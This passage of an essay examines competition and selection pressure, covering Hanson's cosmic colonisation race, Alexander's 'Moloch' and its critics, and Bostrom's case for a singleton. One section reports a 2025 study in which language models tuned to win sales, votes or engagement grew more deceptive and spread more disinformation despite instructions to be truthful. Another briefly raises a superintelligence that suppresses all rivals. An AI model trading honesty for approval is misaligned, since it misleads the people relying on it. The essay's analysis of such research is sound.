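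Colonists use up the fast-growing resources on seeds that mostly die, and that loss is permanent. They leave the slow-growing resources unused, but more patient settlers could arrive later and live on them.

Hanson says leaving out such slower waves is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. He calculates that a second wave from the same starting point would have reached less than half the first wave's volume if it moved at substantially less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed, since 0.79 cubed is about a half. In the worked example, the lineage that keeps half its resources moves at 82 percent of its rivals' speed, so if it could live on what they left behind, it would occupy a region about 56 percent as large as theirs.

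How well a civilization could live around these stars after the race depends on how much of their resources the race had used up. "Burning the Cosmic Commons" doesn't estimate this loss, although its title suggests a large one. Its equations are compatible with losing anywhere from a millionth of all resources to most of them.

If the model is right, there should be a wall of settlement activity at some distance from Earth, and fewer fast-growing resources nearby than one would expect from physics. Astronomers might also find abandoned mines and launchers, or the remains of seeds that died in flight. When Hanson wrote, nobody had looked closely enough to find these things or rule them out.

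### Racing first and enjoying later

In 2012, Carl Shulman considered how much would be lost in such a race. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill the stars with people leading happy and interesting lives, while the "Locusts" want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do nearly as well as the Locusts, although the worked example might suggest that the Locusts would take almost everything. The Eudaimonians could race just as hard and put off producing good lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies within their range.

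The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions to change behaviour at the end of the race. Any probe needs a lot of data for navigation and manufacturing, and Shulman suggested that the extra instructions might increase that data by only about a billionth. Because data makes up little of a probe's mass, he thought the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days at close to light speed. Collisions and differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

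If there were unlimited space to settle, even this handicap would eventually be decisive. Shulman replied that the expansion of the universe limits the race to galaxies within some billions of light-years, which isn't far enough for such a small difference to matter. He also thought error correction would keep the instructions intact on the journey.

The Eudaimonians would still burn resources early in the race, when a little extra speed could decide who gets many later stars. But as the universe fills up, fewer stars are left to win, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last ones they settled. If the two sides split the universe evenly and without waste, the Eudaimonians would get half as much as if they had been alone, which is a large loss but far from the near-total loss that the word "Locusts" suggests.

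This argument seems right about what selection can do. Selection at the front acts only on what colonies do there. The lineage in the worked example falls behind because it spends half its resources during the race. A colony that intends to make art in five billion years would keep up if it launched as many seeds as its rivals in the meantime. Hanson could therefore be right about how frontier colonists behave but wrong about what they value.

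The disagreement depends mostly on whether colonists can preserve a goal that they don't act on. Hanson allows preferences to change from one colony to the next, and nothing at the front penalises a colony that forgets why it was racing. The worked example has 333 generations in the first 10,000 light-years, any of which could forget the goal. Shulman's argument requires error correction to prevent this for the whole journey, even in colonies intelligent enough to rewrite their own goals. It also requires that the Eudaimonians can hold the stars they have claimed after they stop racing.

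The Eudaimonians must also start with a large share of the front and compete as aggressively as everyone else for as long as the race lasts. Few human institutions have been that patient, but it may be easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a person.

### Fewer and longer hops

The assumption that settlement takes many generations is also open to challenge. In his talk *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Stuart Armstrong calls it "easy" to settle every galaxy that people could ever reach, though he stresses the quotation marks. He and Anders Sandberg had worked out a plan in which a civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send probes directly to all of these galaxies. Each probe then copies itself and sends the copies to the stars of the galaxy it reaches.

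This takes about two rounds of copying, whereas crossing a galaxy the size of the Milky Way in hops of 30 light-years would take more than three thousand rounds. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) points out that the short distances in Hanson's model produce its many generations, and therefore its evolutionary pressure. Two rounds leave little time for selection to favour one kind of settler over another.

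Suppose that 63 percent of the seeds in the worked example are lost over a million light-years rather than ten. The best plan is still to wait 272 years and launch about twenty seeds, but the best hop is now three million light-years, farther than the Andromeda galaxy. A lineage that keeps half its resources still has to wait about 71 years longer, but the journey takes six million years, so a slightly shorter route could make up for the delay.

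The main question is how dangerous the space between the stars is. Hanson leaves the death rate open, and his colonists make many short hops only if it is high. The chance of getting through dust falls exponentially with distance, as in the worked example, but Sandberg found that the risk from objects larger than a kilometre is negligible even on high estimates of how common they are. Grains of about a tenth of a millimetre or less could be dangerous over interstellar distances if space contains enough of them, though a shield could probably stop them at moderate speeds. He calls the model behind part of this estimate "somewhat doubtful", so the question is still open. Better measurements of dust could help settle it.

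Groups still have an incentive to race when probes travel in long hops. Sandberg considers two groups of the same species that start from the same place at the same time. The group with more resources can send identical probes to the same targets and give each one more energy, so it wins unless the other group surprises it.

The weaker group might do this by settling nearby stars first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group uses 80 percent of a solar system's resources to reach a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. The other group's slower ships would take 361 years. If it first spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources from its surroundings, it can build faster ships and win, in the best case after 214 years. Sandberg calls the stronger group's choice a major strategic mistake, since it could have gathered the same resources itself. The example makes something like Hanson's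 short hops worthwhile again, at least for a first stage, because nearby stars can provide fuel for reaching distant ones.

### Whether spending more would win more

If a few long hops are enough, the remaining question is how much of their resources racers would use on each, which people debated in a recent online exchange about Hanson's paper. One side argued that a civilisation could send a huge number of probes at nearly the maximum speed with a tiny fraction of its resources, so burning more would gain nothing. The other side argued that the energy needed to accelerate a ship rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light, so racers trying to outrun each other would end up turning nearly all their matter into propulsion.

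Relativity supports part of each view. The table shows a ship's kinetic energy as a multiple of the energy contained in its mass, and the time it needs to travel 100,000 light-years.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Energy (multiple of the ship's mass-energy) | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 111,111 years |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 101,010 years |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 100,100 years |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 | 100,010 years |

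Each extra nine in a ship's speed, as a fraction of light speed, takes more than three times as much energy as the one before and saves about a tenth as much time. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 of light speed saves only 90 years on a 100,000-year journey. The time saved isn't worth the energy for someone travelling alone, but it is plenty if the first to arrive gets the whole star. The two sides disagree about how much a small lead is worth and whether racers would reach a physical speed limit before they ran out of resources to burn.

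Sandberg's calculations favour the view that the racing groups would reach a limit. If a group makes a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and converts the rest into energy perfectly, the highest speed it can give them is √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. It can reach 87 percent of light speed by converting half its resources into energy, and 99.5 percent by converting nine-tenths. But a solar system has so many resources, and a probe can be so small, that the absolute amounts needed are modest. He estimates that one solar system has enough mass to send more than five thousand tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at about 96 percent of light speed.

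At much higher speeds, gas and dust would damage any ship made of ordinary matter. Sandberg finds that even at an extreme upper limit on speed, which ordinary matter probably couldn't approach, a group would need resources from a region only 464 times as wide as it would need at 87 percent of light speed. He concludes that powering the expansion would take a very small part of the resources the settlers could reach.

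Racers who couldn't go any faster could still send more ships. Sandberg compares probes at the speed limit to lottery tickets, and he accepts that sending enough of them could use up any amount of resources. One participant in the exchange offered a simple model. Two groups each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each burns some of what it owns and wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total burned. In equilibrium, each group burns half of its holdings and gets half of the second galaxy, so it ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy. If both had burned almost nothing, each could have had about one galaxy.

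The model assumes that extra effort always wins a larger share. This might be true if groups fight over each star as they arrive, but it would be false if the first working probe to arrive decided who got the star and a few dozen probes were enough to make it nearly certain that at least one would arrive.

Even if extra effort always helped, racers could burn only what they already held, so the total loss would depend on the length of the hops. Suppose settlers burn everything they have before each hop and stop when nothing is left to reach. If the last hop doubles the radius of the settled region, they will have burnt the resources in one-eighth of the final volume. If it adds only 1 percent to the radius, they will have burnt 97 percent. Long hops would therefore limit waste as well as selection. The worst case is a long series of short hops, with settlers burning everything in each new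 settlement to reach the next.

That case also requires settlers to burn a star quickly. During a stop of 272 years, a star like the Sun gives off less than 3 parts in 100 million of the light it will produce in its lifetime, so colonists who depended on starlight would use almost none of it before they left. They would need a much faster way to turn matter into energy. The participant who proposed the model suggested feeding matter to small black holes, though nobody knows whether that is practical.

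Another participant once thought that uncoordinated settlement would probably waste most of a galaxy's resources. After looking into the physics, they put the chance at about 30 percent and said there were no strong arguments either way. That seems fair, because a high estimate depends on short hops between stars, fast burning of resources, and a contest in which extra effort keeps bringing gains, and none of these has been established.

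Sandberg thinks settlement could do harm even if propulsion takes little energy. He holds that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the very distant future, when a much colder universe would allow far more computation for the same energy, and that using them too early could lose a factor of 10^30. Groups that feared losing their stars would have a reason to use them at once. Sandberg adds that groups lose the ability to enforce agreements as they spread apart, so they would have to establish any rules against early use before they lost contact.

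## How competition makes everyone give up the same value

A group that uses up its stars early because rivals might otherwise take them is in a multipolar trap, which Alexander describes in "Meditations on Moloch". Competitors who sacrifice a shared value for an advantage prosper, and the others copy them or disappear. Once all the remaining competitors have made the same sacrifice, they have lost the value and none is further ahead than before. Alexander expects this to happen to one value after another until they have nothing left to trade for an advantage.

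Alexander calls the pattern Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice that Allen Ginsberg used as an image of industrial civilisation in his poem *Howl*. The name is partly ironic, since nobody is in charge of a multipolar trap. In his most extreme example, a country has two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and they must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen could hate these rules and still obey them, because each expects the others to enforce them.

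José Luis Ricón, in Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, doubts that such a country would last. Sooner or later someone would tell their family over dinner that the system is absurd. The family would agree, and nobody would kill a relative for saying so. They would then tell trusted friends, and the rules would collapse. His argument seems plausible for a rule that everyone hates and nobody benefits from. Most of the other examples are harder to escape, because each competitor gains something by making things worse.

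### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander's clearest example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so with a thousand farms polluting, they all earn nothing. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every owner runs one, each farm earns $700 a month.

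An owner called Steve then disconnects his filter. He earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. The others notice and start to disconnect theirs. If *k* farms have no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*.

| Farms without a filter | Profit without a filter | Profit with a filter | Total profit on the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
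| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

Suppose *m* of the other owners have already disconnected. An owner who keeps her filter earns 700 − *m* dollars a month, and one who disconnects earns 999 − *m*. She gains $299 by disconnecting, whatever the others do. But this costs each of the other 999 owners $1, so the owners' combined income falls by $700 a month. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone had a filter.

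By the time 400 owners have disconnected their filters, Steve wants a pact to use them. Everyone signs except an owner called Mike, who now earns $999 while the others earn $699, and the pact starts to break down. Each owner has some reason to want a pact, but often has a stronger reason to stay out of it while the others sign.

Ricón thinks the owners could solve this with a better contract, one that binds nobody unless all thousand sign. Once they had signed, a court would fine anyone who disconnected their filter. Mike could no longer refuse to sign and still benefit from water the others keep clean, because without his signature there is no contract and everyone earns nothing. If he signs, he earns $700.

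Mike could still demand to be paid for signing. If each of the others gave him $100 a month, he would earn $100,600 and they would earn $600, which is better than nothing. Ricón replies that the courts would have to settle who has the right to pollute the lake, and concedes that this would not be trivial.

Ricón uses the contract to defend libertarianism, but it is close to what Alexander recommends. Alexander says that governments end traps by making agreements and enforcing them, and that many other institutions can do the same. Ricón's contract has both parts. The fish farm owners can escape the trap because a court that has authority over them, and doesn't compete with them, can enforce their agreement.

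### Self-interest and selection

Alexander divides his fourteen examples into two groups. In ten, competition is intense enough to eliminate anyone who holds back. In the other four, such as university admissions and the United States Congress, it only keeps a bad system in place. For deciding whether anyone needs a singleton, this distinction matters less than whether a trap requires only self-interested people or also requires selection over time.

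The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case of self-interest. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither betrayed. The fish farms face the same dilemma with a thousand players. Countries in an arms race face it too, and spend between 5 and 30 percent of their budgets on defence because a neighbour might invade if they didn't. Parents may also face it when they compete for houses near good schools. If every couple takes a second job to bid more, they end up with the same houses and less time with their children.

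People in these traps can usually see what is happening and would give something up to get out. An enforceable agreement changes what each of them gains by defecting, so it works even if no one becomes a better person. The owner who faces a $400 fine for disconnecting a $300 filter keeps it running.

Alexander uses rats who settle an island full of food to illustrate how selection can eliminate a value without any rat wanting or even understanding the change. At first the rats have time to compose great works of art. Each pair has a dozen children, and within a few generations the island holds ten thousand rats, as many as it can feed. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art. A sect that limits itself to two children per couple also disappears, because its neighbours outnumber it.

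Cancer is another example. A cell that puts its resources into copying itself leaves more descendants than its neighbours until the body dies. Ricón objects that this isn't the same sort of trap, because cells don't make decisions, and a cell that understood its situation would hold back to avoid dying with the body. He is right that cells have no incentives in the ordinary sense, but this makes the problem harder to solve, because nobody can make an agreement with them.

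Markets combine self-interest and selection. The owner of a clothing factory may cut wages to keep rivals from undercutting him, which is self-interest. If he refuses on principle, he may go bankrupt and a less scrupulous owner may buy his machines, which is selection. Ricón points out that markets are much less blind than evolution, since firms can learn from one another and prepare for shortages. That makes agreements between firms possible, but some firms still go bankrupt.

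An agreement can end a trap that depends on self-interest, because the people who sign it are the ones who would otherwise defect. But selection keeps producing new competitors who never signed. Ricón suggests that the rats could limit how much they eat and punish any that take more. They would have to watch every litter indefinitely, though, and one sect that found a loophole could undo the agreement generations later. An agreement at the lake could fail in the same way if new farms opened every year or if the most profitable farms bought up the rest.

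Permanent policing can still work for a long time. The immune system destroys many cells that start to multiply out of control, and most people die of something other than cancer, but a body only has to last about eighty years.

### What holds the traps back

People still have art, friends and weekends, which is odd if the pattern is so general. Alexander gives four reasons why they do, and considers only the last a good one.

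The first is *excess resources*. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, and for a while they don't have to compete. Alexander thinks people are living through such a period now, which Hanson calls the dreamtime.

*Physical limits* also help. A slave owner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would get less work from them, so even a heartless owner stops short of the worst possible treatment. Alexander, drawing on the historian John Moes, adds that ancient owners often paid their slaves and let them buy their freedom because this was more profitable, and that the harsher slavery of the American South was probably inefficient. Ricón disputes this, citing the economic historian Robert Fogel, who found that Southern slavery was efficient. If Fogel is right, physical limits still allow a great deal of cruelty.

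Slow reproduction is another physical limit. Supporters of Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours very large families, have calculated that they could grow from 2 percent to half of the population in three generations if they had eight children per couple and everyone else had two. As with the Hutterites, this works only if the children stay, and Alexander found an admission in one of the movement's articles that 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, only 1.6 of the eight would stay and the movement would shrink by a fifth each generation, a problem it would not have if it could copy its adult members.

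Alexander calls the third restraint *utility maximisation*. Companies compete partly by satisfying customers, and politicians by satisfying voters. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let its coffee get too bad, or Americans won't buy it, and it can't treat its workers too badly, or they will leave. This protects people only while the plantation needs them. If it finds a pesticide that raises yields but secretly makes customers ill, it can use the pesticide without losing sales. If a baby boom leaves five workers competing for every job, it can cut wages, and if someone invents a coffee-picking robot, it can dismiss everyone. It never had a reason to protect a rare bird that neither its customers nor its workers care about.

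The remaining restraint is *coordination*. Besides governments, Alexander's examples include guilds, religions, friendships and a class of students who shun anyone who cheats. He warns that the people who run such institutions also compete for votes, jobs and status, so the institutions can fall into the same kind of trap.

He then argues that technology weakens all four. Drugs and tracking devices could let an owner get more work out of slaves than their bodies now allow. Minds that copy themselves would use up the excess resources. Robots would make most people unnecessary, first as workers and then, once they had no wages, as customers. Better propaganda would let politicians win votes without governing well. The internet makes it easier for people to organise, but it also allows markets that no government can trace or stop. If someone builds a machine much more intelligent than people,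 Alexander expects it to hold most of the power, so coordinating against it would fail.

The argument about copying seems the strongest, because copying would remove two restraints at once. The argument is one-sided as a claim about technology in general, though. Technology creates new things to sacrifice, but it also makes some sacrifices pointless. If someone invented a filter that cost less than $1 a month, every fish farmer would use it without any agreement, because her own pollution costs her $1 a month. Satellites have made it easier to check whether countries are keeping arms-control treaties. Alexander's conclusion holds only if harmful inventions outweigh helpful ones in the long run, and he gives examples of this but no general reason to expect it.

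### How often people escape

Ricón thinks Alexander is too pessimistic, mainly because Alexander assumes people are completely selfish. Ricón suggests that making them 95 percent selfish would be nearly enough to change the outcome. He also cites *Prisoners and Their Dilemma*, a 2013 paper by Khadjavi and Lange, as evidence that even real prisoners often cooperate.

At the lake, 5 percent would not be enough. An owner who values a neighbour's dollar at five cents would count the harm from her pollution as about $50 a month, much less than the $299 she gains by polluting. To keep her filter, she would have to value that dollar at about thirty cents. A little unselfishness can therefore solve traps in which the temptation is small compared with the total harm, but the fish farmers would still need a contract. Unselfishness helps even less where there is selection. An owner who keeps her filter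 out of kindness earns $300 less than her neighbours, so if some farms go bankrupt, hers is likely to be among them.

Ricón also argues that most real dilemmas are repeated, which makes cooperation rational. If every owner will disconnect as soon as anyone else does, cheating earns $299 once and then costs $700 every month. This threat should work well between two neighbours, but among a thousand, a single owner like Mike could trigger it and ruin everyone, including those who carried it out.

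Ricón's evidence about governments is more mixed. On whether countries compete by cutting regulation, he cites Wheeler (2001), who found no such race in air pollution, and Olney (2013), who found some evidence of one in employment protection. Around the end of 2015, he thought the world was moving away from arms races, but military budgets have since risen in much of the world.

In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's examples and finds that most turn out better than the theory predicts. Manufacturers don't keep putting poison in the coffee. Many families spend reasonable amounts on housing, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. Even people in Malthusian conditions have usually had lives outside work. He thinks readers despair because they picture something close to perfect competition, in which everyone must make any sacrifice that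 anyone can make for an advantage.

In economics, *perfect competition* means a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, complete information and free entry, so that prices fall to the cost of making one more unit. The sequel, *Perfect Competition*, claims that perfect competition destroys everything of value except what people compete over. Since valuable things still exist, competition must be imperfect.

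That overstates what perfect competition destroys. In the textbook model, it removes firms' profits, but customers benefit from lower prices and firms still compete for workers. Wages fall to subsistence only if workers become extremely abundant, as in the Malthusian forecast for uploads, which depends on how fast the population grows rather than on how perfect the market is.

Mowshowitz's list is good evidence that traps usually stop short of their worst outcome. Alexander would agree, since he proposed the four restraints to explain why they have done so. The two disagree more about how gloomy to be about the present than about the distant future. Mowshowitz accepts that the ordinary sources of resilience would not be enough against artificial general intelligence or a similarly powerful optimiser.

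### Information, and an experiment on winning audiences

Soon after the essay appeared, Stuart Armstrong argued that even intense competition need not destroy everything people value. The outcome depends partly on whether a competitor needs to do well at several things or only one. If a political party can win through appearance alone, competition will push it to give up substance, but if it also needs some voters who care about policy, it has to keep a minimum of both.

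Armstrong also thought that better information could enforce such minimums. Journalists could easily interest readers in a story about poisoned coffee, and a reliable theory of nutrition would make harmful food harder to sell. But companies can restrict information. The American food industry, for example, has successfully lobbied for laws against filming how farms treat animals. Information also protects only what the audience cares about, so it would not protect the rare bird.

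In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when competitors adapt to what an audience rewards. Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* traces the title to Alexander's essay. El and Zou optimised large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to win approval in three simulations, where the models wrote as companies selling products, candidates in elections and people seeking attention on social media. They then compared the gains in success with changes in harmful behaviour.

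| Setting | Gain in success | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became less honest even when their instructions told them to remain truthful. This illustrates how a multipolar trap starts. Deception can emerge without anyone wanting it if the process rewards approval and deceptive messages sometimes get more of it. The result also suggests that telling competitors to be honest won't restrain them much if the process rewards something else.

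The figures are relative increases, so the largest one means that disinformation nearly tripled, but it could still be a small share of all posts if it was rare at the start. Success and dishonesty also rose together, but that doesn't prove the dishonesty caused the success. The models may have learned a more vivid style that won over audiences and happened to come with more false claims.

The experiment can't show that honest competitors would eventually disappear. Real customers return bad products and warn their friends, and regulators can fine companies that lie. A developer could also change what the training rewards, though a company that did so alone might lose the extra 6.3 percent of sales to a rival. The case for a singleton depends on whether such restraints would hold for centuries against competitors that keep finding new ways around them, and a simulation of this kind provides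 little evidence about that.

### From the traps to the Gardener

Coordination is the only restraint Alexander trusts, so he looks for a coordinator that is not caught in a trap. He considers a monarch, who in theory has already won every competition and can do what is best for everyone. But the country would then depend on one man's whims, and Alexander says that choosing between central authority and freedom means trading off tyranny against failures of coordination. Monarchs also still have to compete, because they must keep their generals and officials loyal. Ricón points out that they face other monarchs too, so the argument would work only for a monarch of the whole world.

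Alexander makes much the same objection to people who hope to protect a single well-run society, which he calls a walled garden. Such a society might ban dangerous research and make its economy serve human interests. Outsiders who did neither could still overwhelm it with armies, diseases, ideas or cheaper goods. The society could join the race to the bottom, or spend more and more of its resources on keeping them out. He concludes that a garden is safe only when nothing exists outside it, so a "Gardener" has to rule the entire universe.

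No human government could do this, but Alexander thinks a machine might. He relies on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Once people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. If this happened fast enough, one machine could get so far ahead that it could permanently suppress all competition. If it also shared human values, those values could flourish without having to help anyone compete. If it instead had some arbitrary goal, it would destroy everything else to pursue that goal. Alexander also fears a future in which no one wins and uploads compete until they have edited out whatever makes them human.

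Ricón grants that Alexander's premises imply the need for a Gardener, but he rejects the premises. He thinks the essay makes the danger look bigger by combining ordinary problems that people know how to solve, such as pollution, with speculative ones that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as competing uploads. This criticism seems right. Many of the essay's everyday examples depend mainly on self-interest, and a court or a treaty can solve these problems without a Gardener, so the case for one has to rest on selection among competitors whom no existing authority can control.

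Ricón's example of success with fish farms is weak evidence about minds that can copy themselves in minutes, and he explicitly leaves the problems of uploads and superintelligence unsolved. He would prefer a world with many overlapping institutions, each governing a shared resource such as a lake or the atmosphere, and people who care at least a little about one another. He calls this difficult, but a bit easier than building a superintelligence and then making it good.

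Armstrong suggested that a small amount of coordination might be enough even for an economy of uploads. If people could build unconscious workers out of parts of uploaded minds without harming anyone, humans and conscious uploads could own the economy and live on what it produced. This would turn Bostrom's outsourcing scenario into something like ordinary automation. The owners would still have to keep their property while others might reinvest everything and spend nothing on living well.

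Alexander asserts that no wall could be high enough to block all competition. This is plausible for countries that share a planet, an atmosphere and an internet, but less obviously true for civilisations separated by light-years. If defending a star system took far fewer resources than conquering one, a civilisation that kept its values could survive among hostile neighbours without a singleton to protect it.

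## Why Bostrom holds that only a singleton could control evolution

Alexander's claim that a garden is safe only when nothing exists outside it resembles one that Bostrom had defended ten years earlier, in more careful steps. Bostrom did not number the steps, but his argument amounts to this:

1. If nobody intervenes, competition will eliminate eudaemonic agents or leave them with a negligible share of all resources.
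2. People could prevent this in only two ways. They could stop fitter, non-eudaemonic agents from arising, or they could change the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents keep up.
3. Stopping such agents from arising would not work.
4. Changing the fitness function makes a power less productive.
5. A power that accepts this cost loses ground to rivals that do not, until it becomes marginal, disappears or gives up the policy.
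6. Only a power without rivals can therefore keep the policy for good, and a power without rivals that can also keep order at home is a singleton.

Bostrom only assumes the first premise, and without it the other steps give no reason to want a singleton.

Bostrom also rejects two excuses for doing nothing. The first is that fitter agents deserve to inherit the world. He replies that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but the outcome would still be terrible. The second is that evolutionary theory shows eudaemonic agents are doomed. He replies that the theory implies only that some types spread faster than others under given conditions, and people can change those conditions.

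### Stopping competitors from arising

Copying errors are the easy part of the problem. Software can check a copy against the original. Bostrom adds that engineers could encrypt the control systems of self-replicating machines so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. Doctors could screen embryos for unwanted mutations.

But even a perfect copy of a mind can change as it runs. An upload might rent a new module, enhance its memory and read a persuasive book, and then want to make as many copies of itself as possible. Bostrom doubts that even an advanced society could predict all such effects. To prevent them, it might have to ban enhancement, personal experiments and any reorganisation of society, and he thinks a world "fossilized" in this way would be undesirable in itself.

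Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them to spread. If one such person were uploaded and the number of copies doubled every week, there would be more than eight billion after 33 weeks. Bostrom sees no way to remove such people from the population that is both practical and ethical. He still gives prevention a supporting role, such as through laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

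This seems right about perfect prevention. A society could also let variants arise and try to catch each one early, as the immune system does with cancer cells. That option falls between Bostrom's two, but his argument still applies, because the police would have to reach everyone able to make copies, including those outside the society.

### Taxing what wins

The simplest way to change the fitness function would be to ban outsourcing. Bostrom considers a ban crude because he assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. People would then still outsource the tasks where it helps most, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

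In the earlier example, eudaemonic agents grow at 2 percent a year and outsourcers at 3 percent. Suppose a government wants eudaemonic agents to keep 15 percent of all wealth. Each year, it takes 0.15 percent of the outsourcers' wealth and gives it to the eudaemonic agents. The outsourcers now grow at 2.85 percent. Because the eudaemonic agents own much less, the same money adds 0.85 percentage points to their growth, so they also grow at 2.85 percent and their share stays at 15 percent.

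The policy doesn't need to make eudaemonic agents the fittest type everywhere. Many non-eudaemonic agents would be harmless, and some would be useful, as other species are to people now. Bostrom is mainly concerned with how much eudaemonic agents own in total. He would count it as a gain if unconscious robots owned property but made the economy so productive that eudaemonic agents owned more than before.

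### Why markets might not be enough

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that eudaemonic agents could protect themselves by owning shares in outsourcing companies and living on the dividends. The idea rests on an analogy with people today, who decide for themselves how much to save. Governments don't tax investment to make sure that people still spend money on pleasure.

One reason is that property rights may fail. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents could seize others' property in a coup, take it through many small thefts, or influence governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they are less productive. Even perfect protection of existing property would not cover the cosmic commons, which nobody owns yet.

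Owners may also change. Suppose that in each generation 1 percent of eudaemonic agents stopped being eudaemonic or had children who did, and nobody changed in the other direction. After a hundred generations, about 37 percent of the original lineages would remain eudaemonic. Bostrom suggests that "safety pacts" might slow this drift. Before altering its mind, an upload could copy itself and give the copy authority to undo the alteration for a set period. This might help an upload that wants to keep its values, but it wouldn't protect the values of an upload that is glad to lose them.

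His other reason is the free-rider problem. A million people may all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution will make almost no difference. Suppose every dollar given to a conservation fund brings each of them a benefit worth a hundredth of a cent. The dollar does $100 of good in total, but the giver gets back only that hundredth of a cent, so nobody gives.

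The free-rider problem seems the least serious of the three, because it applies only to people who want *others* to live well. Someone who enjoys dancing has good reason to pay for their own dancing. A national government could deal with much of the rest by enforcing property rights and taxing its citizens to support the fund. But it could not stop a foreign attack or divide up unclaimed stars, and these problems lead Bostrom to argue for a singleton rather than for government in general.

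### Selection between powers

Bostrom grants that a local power might control evolution within its own borders, but he argues that selection would then "reemerge at a higher level", among the powers themselves. The government in the tax example keeps 15 percent of wealth in eudaemonic hands, and its economy grows at 2.85 percent a year. A rival of the same size that lets outsourcers take over grows at 3 percent. After about 460 years, the first economy would be half the size of the second. If both grew a hundred times faster, this would take less than five years.

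The cost depends on how large a eudaemonic share the power wants to keep.

| Share kept by eudaemonic agents | Growth of the restrained power | Years until it is half its rival's size |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.99% | about 6,900 |
| 15% | 2.85% | about 460 |
| 50% | 2.5% | about 140 |
| 90% | 2.1% | about 77 |

Counting doublings is more informative than counting years. With a 15 percent share, the restrained power doubles nineteen times while its rival doubles twenty times, and so falls to half the rival's size, however long that takes. In an economy that doubled every month, as Hanson expects in the age of uploads, this would take twenty months.

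The number of possible doublings is also limited. People now use about one part in twenty trillion of the energy the Sun gives off, so an economy whose energy use grew with its size could double about 44 times before using the Sun's entire output. At that point, the power with a 15 percent eudaemonic share would be about a fifth of its rival's size. A power that kept only 1 percent would still be about nine-tenths of its rival's size. The rival would have to double 300 times to become twice as large as that power, growing by a factor of about 10^90, which is far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Protecting a small eudaemonic population even from ruthless rivals therefore takes few resources, at least while the competition is only about growth.

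The calculation depends on the policy reducing productivity. Bostrom makes an exception for measures that also maximise productivity, and if efficient workers need rest and friends, as Hanson argues, some of what the policy protects would make workers more productive.

### When a smaller power is displaced

The restrained power can fall behind its rival without disappearing. In the 460 years it takes to become half its rival's size, it grows to more than 500,000 times its original size. Its citizens might be content, and small countries today survive beside much larger ones, though often with help from powerful allies.

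A growth gap becomes dangerous when the larger power can use its size to take what the smaller one needs. It might conquer the smaller power or claim empty territory first. If the two trade freely, its companies might also outbid the smaller power's citizens for land and energy. These outcomes also depend on factors other than growth rates, such as how easy defence is or who may buy land. Bostrom says little about any of this. He moves quickly from being outperformed to being "marginalized or extinct", though much of his argument depends on the step between the two.

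Bostrom adds that fear could have an effect sooner than selection, because a power that expects its rivals to overrun it may give up its eudaemonic policies long before any conquest. This is plausible if the danger is five years away, but few governments would abolish leisure because a neighbour might be twice as strong in 460 years.

### The war that ends in an alliance

Bostrom considers one way eudaemonic agents might survive without a singleton to protect them from the start. If property rights collapsed and a general war broke out, alliances would probably include both eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, because advanced agents can negotiate and Bostrom sees no reason to expect all the eudaemonic agents to be on one side. The eudaemonic agents therefore might not die out, as one might expect of the less efficient type in an ecological contest between plants or animals, which can't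 negotiate.

In human politics, an alliance may drop its weaker members after winning. Bostrom imagines that advanced agents could use mind-scanning and motivation-control technology to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance. Coalitions would then compete for undecided agents. If one coalition had 49 percent of military strength, another had 48 percent and eudaemonic agents had the remaining 3 percent, those agents could demand permanent protection from whichever side they joined. If the split were 60 to 37, they would have much less bargaining power.

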